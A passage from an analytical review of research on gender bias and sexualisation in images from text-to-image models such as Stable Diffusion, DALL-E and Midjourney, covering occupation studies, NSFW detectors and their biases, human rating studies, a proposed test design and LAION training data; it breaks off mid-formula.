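Women appear in very different places from men when prompts mention an activity or a job. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, places, objects and occupations. They phrased each prompt in five ways, using terms such as "a person", "someone" and "a colleague", and made 40 pictures per phrasing with each of five open models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion families. One program found the people, and another judged each person's gender from a cropped image to reduce the influence of backgrounds such as a kitchen or a garage. About 2.29 million pictures remained after the researchers removed those with no identifiable person or with both women and men.

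Women made up about 88% of the people looking after babies, 83% of those doing yoga and similar exercise, and 83% of those shopping, but about 8% of those working on cars and 3% of those mowing lawns. Underwear and swimwear appeared with women 83% of the time, and metal objects 21% of the time. Women made up about 1% of the people in construction jobs and in woodworking jobs, including carpenters.

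These figures suggest what the models might draw on when depicting a woman on a building site, since they associate women far more strongly with yoga and clothes than with sawing. The figures don't record pose, or show whether those associations carry over into images of women doing carpentry. Girrbach and colleagues did not examine prompts that name a gender, such as "a female engineer".

The 1% figure also makes it hard to study tradeswomen with neutral prompts. Each prompt produced 200 pictures per model, or 1,000 across the five models, so a typical construction job would yield about ten pictures of women. Comparing women's poses with men's therefore requires prompts that specify women.

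The gender Midjourney defaults to depends on the wording of the prompt. In the Würzburg study, 84% of its portraits of a "person" were women. For *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026) prompted it for 67 occupations without specifying a gender, and 74% of the 134 pictures showed men. Men appeared in 82% of the pictures when the prompt named the occupation and in 66% when it described the role, as in "someone who helps people in hospital".

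In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) looked more closely at the workers depicted. In March and April 2024, they gave the image generators DALL-E 3 and Ideogram the names of occupations from Finnish labour statistics and made four pictures of each occupation with each model. They discarded pictures with hidden faces and the few that showed robots or fantasy characters, which left 602. Another 167 usable pictures showed students and professors.

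About 73% of the 192 women smiled, compared with 30% of the 410 men. The study's closest measure of posing versus working is the "focused" expression, which appeared on 49% of the men and 23% of the women in DALL-E's pictures, and on 39% and 16% in Ideogram's. A typical set of four dental therapists from DALL-E shows both the difference and its limits. The one woman smiles broadly at the viewer with her hands clasped, while one of the three men treats a patient. The other two men aren't working either, and stand with their arms crossed.

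The jobs could account for part of the difference, since women appeared more often in occupations such as nursing, where people expect a smile. Leppälampi and colleagues looked separately at occupations in which women are the majority. The gap in smiling shrank from about 40 percentage points to 32 in both models, so the type of job explains only some of it. However, Ideogram's pictures of these occupations included only 26 men.

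Women also looked younger than men. Only four of the 192 women had greying hair, against 88 of the 410 men. Ideogram's older women tended to wear jewellery and visible make-up, and the researchers describe them as more carefully groomed than the younger ones. This fits the idea that the models emphasise women's looks more than men's, but again, jewellery, make-up and careful grooming aren't in themselves sexualisation.

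The researchers also began coding where people were looking, but dropped this because they saw no evidence of a difference between women and men. They dropped some clothing categories too. The null result for gaze is interesting because one might expect women on display to look at the viewer more often. But it's weaker evidence than a count would be, because the researchers used thematic analysis, in which they refine the categories as they go, and they report no measure of agreement between coders.

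The sample is tiny for occupations like those in Foka's prompts. In jobs where women make up less than a tenth of Finland's workforce, Ideogram produced four pictures of women and DALL-E produced one.

### Bodies and clothes

Unlike these two occupation studies, a University of Toronto study counted revealing clothes (described in Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish, 2026, *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*). The team generated 300 pictures of athletes and non-athletes with DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. For each picture, they recorded body fat, muscle, the fit and type of clothing, how much of the body it exposed, and signs of facial attractiveness such as clear skin and shiny hair.

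Thin bodies and revealing clothing each appeared in 87.5% of the female images. Of the male images, 68.4% showed lean bodies and 54.2% showed muscular ones. The people looked young in all the female images and 93.3% of the male ones. When the prompt asked for an athlete without specifying a sex, 90% of the images showed a man.

The article gives no figure for men in revealing clothing, so there is nothing to compare the 87.5% with. This matters because the images exposed men's bodies too. The University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025) reports that women more often wore revealing clothes like bathing suits, while men were more often shirtless and "hyper-muscular". A shirtless man may well show more skin than a woman in a swimsuit. Every picture of an athlete, male or female, also counted as revealing.

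*The 'Ideal' Body According to AI*, a smaller conference study of the same three platforms, does compare the sexes directly. It covers 48 pictures, half of athletes and half of women. The women's clothing was significantly more revealing than the men's, and the men were significantly more muscular. The coders judged the female athletes to be more objectified than the male athletes, but this finding rests on only 24 pictures. Body fat did not differ significantly between athletes and non-athletes (p = 0.43), because nearly everyone was lean.

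Both studies were about bodies, so they are limited evidence of what models produce by default. The Toronto team asked for female and male bodies, and an image of a body in a swimsuit fits that request. Sports clothes can also be tight for practical reasons.

In *Perpetuating sex gaze in the digital era*, Xie, Tan and Díaz-Soloaga (2025) studied AI-generated images of women posted by users of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. They searched posts from January 2023 to the start of August 2024 for terms such as "Midjourney" and "Stable Diffusion" combined with the word for "female". They removed duplicates and used a detector to exclude pictures that were probably not AI-generated, which left 823 images with 734 distinct female figures. Two people coded them on 19 variables, including age, skin exposure, clothing and role. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where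 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

More than half of the women (57%) showed no exposed skin, which is the result that fits least well with the paper's title. Xie and colleagues attribute this largely to the influence of traditional Asian clothing and see it as a positive sign, because the pictures avoid extreme sexualisation. The women were still very uniform. About 89% were in the two youngest categories, 78% had long hair and 78% had large eyes.

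The warriors in the Weibo sample are probably the closest match to the action heroine in any of these studies. Most had no exposed skin, but the coders classed the clothes of about 62% as feminine. The researchers also describe armour that follows the curves of the body, turning a sign of strength into a way of displaying the woman. This illustrates how action-heroine framing can work without bare skin, but it comes from reading a few chosen pictures, and the paper doesn't say how many of the warriors wore such armour.

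Other warriors wield swords, with their faces hidden or out of focus. Xie and colleagues also object to these, as imitations of men, which leaves few acceptable ways to depict a female warrior. The coding scheme also treats feminine clothing as a sign that a culture marks women out as different, so a large share of dresses counts as evidence for the theory almost by definition.

The sample includes no men, so we can't tell whether slim waists and dramatic armour are specific to women, and male warriors in AI-generated art may have them too. We also don't know the prompts behind most of the pictures, so the Weibo figures can't be used to separate what users requested from what the models added.

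### The missing count of poses and tools

No published study appears to have counted action or dance poses, tools in use or protective gear in AI-generated pictures of women and men at work. The larger studies therefore neither confirm nor refute Foka's description of tradeswomen as action heroines and dancers. They support a milder contrast, in which women smile more than men, look younger and appear less focused on the job. The stereotype of a smiling woman with clasped hands is different from that of a woman crouching in the mud like Lara Croft.

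Several studies address related questions. *Amplification of conventional female gender displays and reinforcement of Asian stereotypes* (2025) analyses pictures of women from a public Facebook group. Its title uses "gender display", Goffman's term for the kind of posing he described. But the pictures came from users, who may have asked for the poses. Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026) offer a codebook for AI-generated images that covers sexualised appearance, smiling, long hair and dresses. Two trained coders agreed closely on all four features in a test on 60 images. The codebook has no category for pose or tools, and it applies those four features only to women, so a researcher would have to extend them to men before comparing the two.

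The dataset from Kamali and colleagues contains Midjourney portraits of one woman and one man in each of 64 occupations, and the accompanying data include a field for pose. However, the curators selected the pictures for realism over several rounds, and may have been especially likely to reject an image such as a woman in a superhero crouch on a girder. One picture of each sex per occupation is also too few to tell whether a pose is typical of Midjourney or occurred by chance.

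Clothing needs to be coded by function because item counts can mislead. In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, some models were more likely to add boots and gloves to women than to men when the prompt mentioned these items. Counting these items as protective gear would make the women seem better prepared for work, even though the boots may have had heels.

### A test that would settle it

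An adequate test would use plain, matched prompts, such as "a photo of a female carpenter at work" and the same prompt with "male", for perhaps twenty occupations. Including some office jobs would show whether any difference is specific to physical work. The prompts would avoid "portrait", which cuts off the body, and probably also "full-length", which may suggest a fashion shoot. A few alternative wordings, like the five that Girrbach and colleagues used, would show whether the result depends on one phrase.

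The researchers would keep every picture, or draw a random sample, and report any refusals. Where a system rewrites prompts, they would save the rewritten text or turn the rewriting off. They would then record simple observations:

- whether the person is upright, bent over the work, crouching, striding or balancing with outstretched arms;
- whether a tool is absent, merely held, or touching the thing it is supposed to work on;
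- which items of protective gear the job requires, and which of them the person is wearing;
- whether the person is looking at the work, at the viewer or elsewhere;
- whether the clothes leave bare any part of the body that the job would require covering.

The coders should not know the hypothesis or, as far as possible, the person's sex. They could judge posture from stick figures and tools from a crop of the hands. Helmets are harder to judge without seeing the head, but a program could detect them and a person could check a sample. Clothing can't really be coded blind, so at least two people should code it independently and report how well they agree.

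A vision model could do much of the initial coding. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) used GPT-4 to describe each person's posture and how much of their body was visible in a large set of images, and three independent coders checked the quality of the output. But GPT-4 was given the whole image and reported gender and posture together, which is a drawback because a model that associates women with dance may be more likely to call a woman's reach for a beam "graceful". Human coders checking the output would therefore have to compare the model's errors for women and men.

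The number of pictures depends on how rare the poses are. Suppose that 10% of women and 5% of men are crouching or striding for no practical reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.95)}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

pictures of each sex per model. Spread over twenty occupations, this is about 22 women and 22 men for each. With five models, the total would be 4,300 pictures, which a coder who spent half a minute on each could finish in about 36 hours. The true requirement would be somewhat larger, because pictures from the same prompt resemble one another, and adding occupations would help more than adding pictures of the same carpenter.

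Studies need to test several models because the Würzburg results differed so much between platforms, and because versions of the same model also differ. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion with American workforce figures for twenty occupations. Women's share of the images fell short of their share of the workforce by an average of 27.6 percentage points in version 2.1, 31.2 in the later Stable Diffusion XL and 20.4 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women's poses might also get worse or better between versions, so we could infer little about DALL-E 3's successors from testing it today.

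The researchers would also need photographs of real tradespeople to find out whether the models exaggerate. Women in stock photographs of building sites may also hold drills as accessories rather than tools, in which case the image models would be copying the pose, not exaggerating it. Photographs that firms take for safety records would be less glamorous and could serve as a comparison.

The test could also produce results that neither Foka nor a sceptic would expect. Women and men might crouch equally often but differ in how often their tools touch the work. Or the women might have the right safety gear but be smiling at the camera, and so resemble Leppälampi's dental therapist more than Lara Croft.

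## Measuring sexualisation with detectors and human raters

Nobody has published a count of poses and tools, but several research teams have tried to measure sexualisation more directly. Some run generated pictures through software built to recognise pornography, and others ask people to rate the pictures. Both methods give each picture a score, which is useful only if it rises and falls with sexualisation.

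### From probabilities to a yes or no

Developers build an NSFW detector by sorting many pictures into categories and training a network to predict the category. The network then gives a new picture a probability for each category, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a detector from the company Freepik with four categories: neutral, low, medium and high. An older open-source detector by the programmer Gant Laborde has five: porn, sexy, hentai (sexual cartoons), artwork and neutral.

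Researchers usually want a rule for turning these probabilities into a yes or no. Abdel Magid and colleagues count a picture as NSFW unless "neutral" has the highest probability of the four. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) uses Laborde's detector and counts a picture as NSFW when "sexy" scores higher than "neutral".

Either rule can give odd results. If Freepik's detector gives a picture 0.40 for neutral, 0.35 for low, 0.20 for medium and 0.05 for high, the picture counts as safe, despite a 60% probability that it is at least slightly suggestive. If Laborde's detector gives another picture 0.70 for porn, 0.15 for neutral and 0.10 for sexy, Ghosh and Caliskan's rule, taken literally, would pass it because "sexy" is below "neutral". Such cases may be rare, but the shares of flagged pictures in different studies are not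 directly comparable.

### The skin exposure ratio

Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured bare skin. A program assigns each pixel of the person to body skin, face skin, clothes, hair or "other", and the skin exposure ratio is

$$\text{skin exposure} = \frac{\text{body skin}}{\text{body skin} + \text{face skin} + \text{clothes} + \text{hair}}.$$

The face counts only in the denominator, because otherwise every close-up portrait would score as revealing. Dividing by the visible person's area also improves on early pornography filters, which divided skin-coloured pixels by all pixels in the picture. Those filters were sensitive to lighting and skin colour and could wrongly flag people in bikinis, especially those with larger bodies, according to *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024).

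This invented example uses three pictures of the same carpenter. In the first, she stands at a bench in work clothes. In the second, she stands at the bench in a tank top and ripped jeans. In the third, she wears close-fitting work clothes and crouches on a beam like Lara Croft. Pixel counts are in thousands, and the last two columns use Freepik's four categories.

| Picture | Body skin | Face | Clothes | Hair | Skin exposure | Neutral / low / medium / high | NSFW? |
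|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work clothes, standing | 12 | 6 | 78 | 4 | 12/100 = 0.12 | 0.86 / 0.10 / 0.03 / 0.01 | No |
| Tank top, standing | 35 | 6 | 55 | 4 | 35/100 = 0.35 | 0.38 / 0.42 / 0.15 / 0.05 | Yes |
| Work clothes, crouching | 9.6 | 4.8 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 9.6/80 = 0.12 | 0.74 / 0.20 / 0.05 / 0.01 | No |

The tank top nearly triples the skin exposure ratio and changes the detector's output from no to yes. The crouch makes the figure smaller but leaves the ratio unchanged, because skin and cloth shrink in proportion. It shifts the detector's probabilities slightly towards "low", but "neutral" remains the highest, so the output is still no. Of Foka's pictures, the bareheaded carpenter in a tank top might well raise both measures, while the crouching site manager in a hard hat and reflective vest probably would not.

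The ratio can also be high when nothing is wrong, as with a swimmer at a pool. Neither instrument takes into account what the subject or task calls for.

### Women by nationality in Stable Diffusion 2.1

Ghosh and Caliskan came across sexualisation while studying which gender and nationality Stable Diffusion gives to "a person". They wrote 136 prompts such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru", covering six continents, 27 countries and the words "person", "man", "woman" and "person of nonbinary gender". They generated 50 pictures per prompt, 6,800 in all, with Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the newest open version. They kept the first results for every prompt, so the sample does not have the selection problem of Foka's pairs.

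The system returned black squares in place of some pictures, with a warning that it had found potentially NSFW content. For women from countries such as Colombia, Venezuela, Mexico and Egypt, about seven to ten of every 50 pictures were black squares. The researchers then ran the pictures through Laborde's detector. The average "sexy" score was 0.63 for Latin American women, 0.26 for "woman", 0.10 for "person of nonbinary gender", 0.06 for "person" and 0.04 for "man".

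They published these averages for individual countries (the sums in the last column are simple additions):

| Prompt | "Sexy" | "Neutral" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| Woman from Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
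| Woman from Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Woman from Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The paper's results section gives 0.11 for British women, but its introduction, table and a picture caption all give 0.16, so 0.16 is more likely to be right. More seriously, the detector divides a total of 1 among five categories, so the averages for any two categories over the same pictures cannot add up to more than 1. In eight of the eleven rows they do, by more than rounding could explain. There must be an error in the scores or the averaging, so the second decimal place is unreliable.

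The gap between Venezuela and Britain is probably too large for such errors to explain, and the researchers also saw the difference when they looked at the pictures. American and European women mostly appeared in headshots, while the pictures of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women showed and accentuated breasts and hips. But the title's phrase "women of color" is too broad, because Ethiopian and Japanese women have the lowest scores in the table and American women score higher than Egyptian women.

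An average score also doesn't measure the share of pictures that are sexualised. An average of 0.26 could mean that about a quarter of the pictures of women were blatantly sexual and the rest were not, or that all were faintly suggestive. In the second case, the "sexy" score might never exceed the "neutral" score, and the yes-or-no rule would then flag no pictures.

Finally, the black squares hid the pictures that Stable Diffusion's own filter considered worst. For Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, the filter blacked out 17 of 150. If the average for these three countries, 0.71, came from the other 133 pictures, and the missing 17 would all have scored 1, the true average would be

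$$\frac{133 \times 0.71 + 17 \times 1}{150} \approx 0.74.$$

In this case the filter made little difference to the average, though it removed more than a tenth of the pictures.

### A newer version of Stable Diffusion

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2.1, now several generations old, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each model generated 13,200 images from prompts such as "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman". The prompts covered women and men, three racial categories (Asian, Black and White), and ten attributes (attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable, happy and their opposites). A "neutral" set named no attribute. Each combination produced 200 images.

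The researchers applied Laborde's detector to the uncropped pictures and counted "hentai", "porn" and "sexy" as NSFW. The detector flagged women more often than men in both versions. When the researchers inspected the pictures, they found that women more often had bare necks, shoulders and cleavage, whatever attribute the prompt mentioned, including attributes unrelated to clothing such as "intelligent" and "unhappy". The difference therefore persisted in the newer model, even though NSFW classifiers had been used to clean its training data.

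The comparison doesn't retest Ghosh and Caliskan's most striking result, the heavy sexualisation of Venezuelan women, because none of its three racial categories is Latin American. Whether newer versions still sexualise Venezuelan women so heavily is still unknown. The pictures don't represent Indian women either, since the "Asian" faces all looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese.

Doh and colleagues also measured something milder, which they call default beautification. They cropped the pictures to the faces and converted each face into a list of numbers in which similar faces lie close together. For each group, they then calculated

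$$L = \text{average distance to "unattractive" faces} - \text{average distance to "attractive" faces}.$$

A positive value means that a set of faces is closer to what the model produces for "attractive". In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the neutral faces were closer to "unattractive". In version 3.5, when the researchers compared the faces using CLIP, women's neutral faces were closer to "attractive" and men's were still closer to "unattractive". The difference between women and men was less clear with face-recognition software, because the neutral faces of White and Black men were also closer to "attractive" on a related correlation measure, though less so than women's.

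The shifts are small, and their statistical significance is overstated. The correlation analysis compared every neutral face with every attractive one, so 200 pictures of each kind became 40,000 pairs. A test that treats those pairs as independent will give a tiny p-value for almost any difference. Good looks alone aren't sexualisation, but the result is still relevant to pictures of work, since a model that makes women prettier without being asked could do the same when the picture is of a woman carpenter.

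The same study found that another common tool, software that classifies people in pictures as women or men, can misclassify many women. One such program, DeepFace, correctly classified 68.7% of the "happy" women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones, compared with at least 98.5% of the men. A researcher who used DeepFace to pick out the women in a mixed collection would keep happy women at about six times the rate of unhappy ones, and might conclude that Stable Diffusion makes nearly all women smiling and attractive. Another program, FairFace, was much more reliable, recognising 91.3% of the unhappy women. Naming the sex in the prompt avoids the problem.

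### What human raters saw

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, used human raters instead of a detector. They asked GPT-4 for positive, negative and neutral adjectives about looks, and combined them with "man", "woman" and "non-binary person" to make 1,496 prompts, such as "a charming man" and "a woman with narrow lips". They gave each prompt to two image models, once as written and once expanded by a language model, which produced 5,984 images.

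The two image models were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which its developers trained only on images marked as safe for work. The researchers chose 1,200 pictures for rating, with equal numbers for each gender and each type of adjective. They recruited 60 frequent social media users aged 20 to 35 in the United Kingdom. Recruitment was open to women and non-binary people, although the published breakdown lists all 60 as women. Three participants rated each picture from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work).

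About 56% of the ratings were 1, 12% were 2, 10% were 3, and the remaining 22% were in the upper half of the scale. The headline result that 22% of the images contained explicit content is based on these upper-half ratings, but "explicit" is too strong for all of them because a rating of 4 might mean a low neckline. The question also asked about "nudity or sexualised" content together, so the ratings don't distinguish a naked person from a clothed person in a seductive pose.

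F-Lite was trained on 80 million images labelled safe, but its ratings did not differ significantly from Stable Diffusion's. Both models produced some nudity even when no one tried to bypass their safeguards. The labels on F-Lite's training images may have been unreliable, or the model may have learned enough about bodies from individually harmless pictures to produce sexualised ones.

The results for women and men are more surprising. Women with neutral prompts had the lowest average rating, and the table shows how far each other group's average was above theirs. A value of 0.47 means almost half a point higher on the six-point scale.

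| | Negative prompts | Neutral prompts | Positive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.47 | 0 | +0.19 |
| Men | +0.49 | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Non-binary people | +0.42 | +0.43 | +0.25 |

Women and men had almost the same sexualisation ratings with neutral prompts, but men had significantly higher ratings with positive prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that image models sexualise only women. It also means that the adjective in the prompt can matter more than the person's sex.

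Compared with neutral prompts, negative prompts led to more sexualised pictures of women and men but made practically no difference for non-binary people, although Dinkar and colleagues conclude that the effect held regardless of gender. The published tables don't state which group's average was subtracted from which, so the direction of all these differences has to be taken from the paper's text, though someone could check it using the public code.

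Unflattering prompts produced more sexual pictures, and Dinkar and colleagues see this as a way of objectifying people who don't fit the usual standard of beauty. The adjectives themselves may be part of the explanation. The negative ones included "flabby", "bony" and "scrawny", and a picture can show that someone is bony by showing them shirtless. The positive ones included "toned", "voluptuous" and "alluring", which are close to a request for sexual appeal. But neutral prompts could also describe bodies, for example as "pear-shaped", so this can't be the whole explanation.

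The differences are modest. The published test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.65 for the ratings, so the difference of 0.47 between negative and neutral prompts for women is about 0.28 standard deviations. The raters agreed only moderately about sexualisation, with a Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted like Cohen's kappa) of 0.57, compared with 0.77 for skin tone. They also saw the prompt above each picture, so they knew whether it was supposed to show an "alluring" woman or a "plain" man, which may have influenced their ratings.

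The researchers also point out that non-binary people looked younger with negative prompts than women did, and had higher sexualisation ratings than women with neutral prompts. They call this combination troubling. It would be if the pictures with the youngest faces were also the most sexualised, but two separate group averages don't establish that.

These ratings do not overturn the earlier findings about women, because the prompts were about looks, the models were different, and the raters judged overall impressions rather than exposed shoulders. But the studies disagree about the simplest case. Doh and colleagues' detector flagged women more often than men, while Dinkar and colleagues' raters saw no difference with neutral prompts. Either the pictures differed, or the detector and the raters responded to different things.

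### Do detectors flag women too readily?

The detectors may be biased. If a detector gives a woman a higher score than a man who is equally dressed and posed, a gap between women's and men's scores may come from the detector rather than the image model. Doh and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, citing *'There is no standard'* (2023), a Guardian investigation in which Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann found that such software tends to flag more images of women than of men as sexually suggestive.

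Riccio and colleagues tested three detectors on 3,173 works tagged "female-nude" or "male-nude" in the online collection WikiArt. They treated all artistic nudity as safe, so they counted every flag as an error.

| Detector | Female nudes wrongly flagged | Male nudes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% |

Two of the three detectors wrongly flagged women significantly more often than men, while OpenNSFW2 was about equally bad for both sexes. All three flagged 81 works in common, and 75 of these included a female body. But the collection has about four times as many female nudes as male ones, so even an unbiased detector would mostly flag pictures of women.

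A detector that flags more paintings of naked women than of naked men could be responding to a real difference between the paintings. For centuries, painters have posed naked women to be looked at, and they may have posed naked men more often as heroes or anatomical studies. To distinguish this from bias in the detector, a researcher would need pictures of women and men with the same pose, clothing and framing. The artist's style matters too. The three detectors all flagged 11 of 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, whose figures are more stylised. Image models also differ in style, so a detector may score two models differently even if their images show people in similar clothing and poses.

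The bias found in two detectors looks too small to explain the whole gap between women and men in the Stable Diffusion results. Those detectors wrongly flagged paintings of women at 1.5 to 1.7 times the rate for men, while Ghosh and Caliskan's average "sexy" score for women was 6.5 times the score for men. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a ratio of error rates and the other is a ratio of average scores from a different detector. A general bias against women also can't explain why Venezuelan women scored so much higher than British women. That would take a separate bias related to nationality or skin colour, and the low scores for Ethiopian women are evidence against a simple effect of darker skin.

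Ghosh and Caliskan also argue that their scores are more likely to be too low than too high, because earlier research found that their detector missed NSFW pictures that human annotators recognised. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the detector could still miss a larger share of the sexual pictures of men than of women, which would understate sexualisation overall but exaggerate the gap between them. Their own inspection of the pictures is better evidence, although they give no measure of how well different people agreed about the sexualisation they saw.

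Human checks would be more convincing if researchers reported the detector's errors separately for women and men. For example, several people could rate 200 flagged and 200 unflagged pictures of each sex without knowing the detector's answers. If they disagreed with 30% of the flags on women and 10% of the flags on men, the researchers could correct the totals. But raters may also find a bare shoulder more sexual on a woman than on a man, and then the correction would only bring the detector into line with a common prejudice.

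Abdel Magid and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing pictures before and after a change. They optimised pictures to please various preference models and found that this could raise both NSFW flags and skin exposure, more for women than for men. If $x_0$ is the original picture and $x^*$ the optimised one, they measured

$$\Delta_{\text{NSFW}} = \text{NSFW}(x^*) - \text{NSFW}(x_0),$$

where each term is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. If a detector wrongly flags a woman because of her long hair, it will probably flag her both times, and the error cancels out.

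The method can still be biased if a detector flags women at a lower level of exposure than men. Suppose that exposure runs from 0 (fully covered) to 10 (naked), and the detector flags women from 4 upwards but men only from 6. If optimisation moves a woman and a man from 3 to 5, the detector flags only the woman, so she contributes an increase of 1 and he contributes 0, although their clothing changed equally. The skin exposure ratio has no threshold, so if it also rises more for women than for men, a lower threshold for women can't be the whole explanation.

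Using several measures is worthwhile when they have different weaknesses. A detector may associate women with pornography, while the program that calculates the skin exposure ratio could mistake a beige shirt for skin, so the two are unlikely to produce the same false gap. But both respond to nudity, so their agreement would not help measure action-heroine or dance-like framing.

### When the detector becomes a filter

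Companies also use detectors to block pictures, as Stable Diffusion's filter did by replacing them with black squares. A bias that would exaggerate sexualisation in a study causes a filter to remove harmless pictures of women. With NudeNet's error rates for painted nudes, a filter would block 83 of every 1,000 harmless pictures of women and 55 of every 1,000 harmless pictures of men. The rates are presumably much lower for people in everyday clothes, but a user who wants an illustration of a female swimmer or a breastfeeding mother may often find it blocked.

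Developers can make a filter more permissive, but it will then let more pornography through. In Riccio and colleagues' tests, Private Detector wrongly flagged 21.5% of 143 contemporary artworks that social media companies had removed, compared with 34.7% for NudeNet and 47.9% for OpenNSFW2. Its rate was lower mainly because it flagged less nudity in general, and it caught only 72.2% of actual pornography, while the other two caught about 95%.

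Filters also make a model harder to study. If a company blocks the most sexual pictures before anyone sees them, researchers will underestimate how sexual the model's pictures are. If it blocks pictures of women more readily than pictures of men, the remaining pictures may show a smaller difference between the sexes than the model created. The remaining pictures are what matter to users, but the blocked ones are just as important for finding the cause of the difference, so researchers should at least report how many were blocked for each sex.

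Filtering may also reduce sexualisation without removing it. Ghosh and Caliskan informally tried Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion designed to suppress inappropriate content during generation. For prompts whose pictures had average "sexy" scores of 0.6 to 0.8 in ordinary Stable Diffusion, the safer version's pictures still scored 0.4 to 0.5. Those scores were higher than ordinary Stable Diffusion's average for "woman".

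Taking context into account is more promising. Riccio and colleagues used CLIP to compare each picture with phrases such as "fine art nudity" and "sexually explicit nudity". With ten phrases, this method correctly passed 84.7% of the censored artworks, more than any of the three detectors, although it caught only 82.8% of the pornography. A developer could compare a picture of a carpenter with descriptions of someone dressed for carpentry and someone dressed for a photo shoot. This might flag a carpenter wearing a tank top on a high beam, whom an ordinary detector would pass. But if CLIP's training images rarely show women dressed for carpentry, the comparison may be biased.

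## Training data and the filter for attractive pictures

An image model learns about women in carpentry from the pictures its developers collected and chose to keep. Researchers know most about the collections of LAION, a non-profit that gathers links to web pictures together with their alt text, the short description a website provides for people who can't see a picture. Its LAION-400M collection has about 400 million of these pairs, and the later LAION-5B has 5.86 billion. Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B.

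### What the web supplied

For *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed ordinary words into the search page for LAION-400M. "Aunty", "mummy", "Indian", "Latina", the Spanish word for grandmother and even "small" all returned pictures that clearly came from pornographic websites.

The search page used CLIP to match words with pictures, so the results could have reflected CLIP's associations as well as the collection itself. The researchers therefore also took every image-caption pair whose caption contained a chosen word, and counted those where the caption or the picture's web address contained any of seven explicit terms. The last column shows how many of these matches LAION had automatically labelled "unlikely" to be NSFW.

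| Word in caption | Pairs | With an explicit term | Of these, rated "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 9,327 (79%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 4,013 (38%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.5%) | 1,623 (59%) |

In the original count, more than a quarter of the pairs for "Latina" contained an explicit term, though in some of them the term appeared only in the web address. Some sources give the figure as a fifth of captions.

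The count is also loose, because the seven terms include "hot" and "adult" as well as "porn" and "sex". A caption for a nun costume in adult sizes would be counted. If the program looked for strings of letters rather than whole words, it would also have counted "photo", which contains "hot". Birhane and colleagues take the disagreement in the last column as a sign that LAION's label was unreliable. It could equally mean that the word list caught many harmless pictures, which someone would have to check by looking at a sample. The researchers also give no figure for "Latino" or for captions in general, so the table doesn't show how much worse the results are for the words for women.

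The searches still clearly show that ordinary words for women led to pornography. LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the collection was NSFW, which could be true overall even if the share was far higher for certain words. The link between these words and pornography may help explain why Stable Diffusion 2.1 sexualised women from Venezuela and Colombia so heavily. The match isn't perfect, however. Ghosh and Caliskan's scores for Indian women were well below those for women from most of the Latin American countries they list, although "desi" had a higher share of explicit terms than "Latina".

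Most pictures of women in the collection are not pornographic. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used software to label almost 200 million people in the collection. About 42% were men and 35% were women, and the software couldn't assign the rest to one sex. The topics most distinctive of white women included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, but also surfing and BMX. Those for white men included ice hockey, motor racing and management.

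### What CLIP learned about women

CLIP learned from web pictures of this kind. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues tested nine versions of it in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (2022). OpenAI had trained eight on its own web collection, and the ninth was an open version trained on LAION-400M.

CLIP turns each picture and each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The cosine similarity between two embeddings is higher when CLIP considers the picture and the text a better match. For a picture $w$ and two sets of phrases, $A$ and $B$, the researchers calculated

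$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b).$$

They then compared two sets of pictures, $X$ and $Y$:

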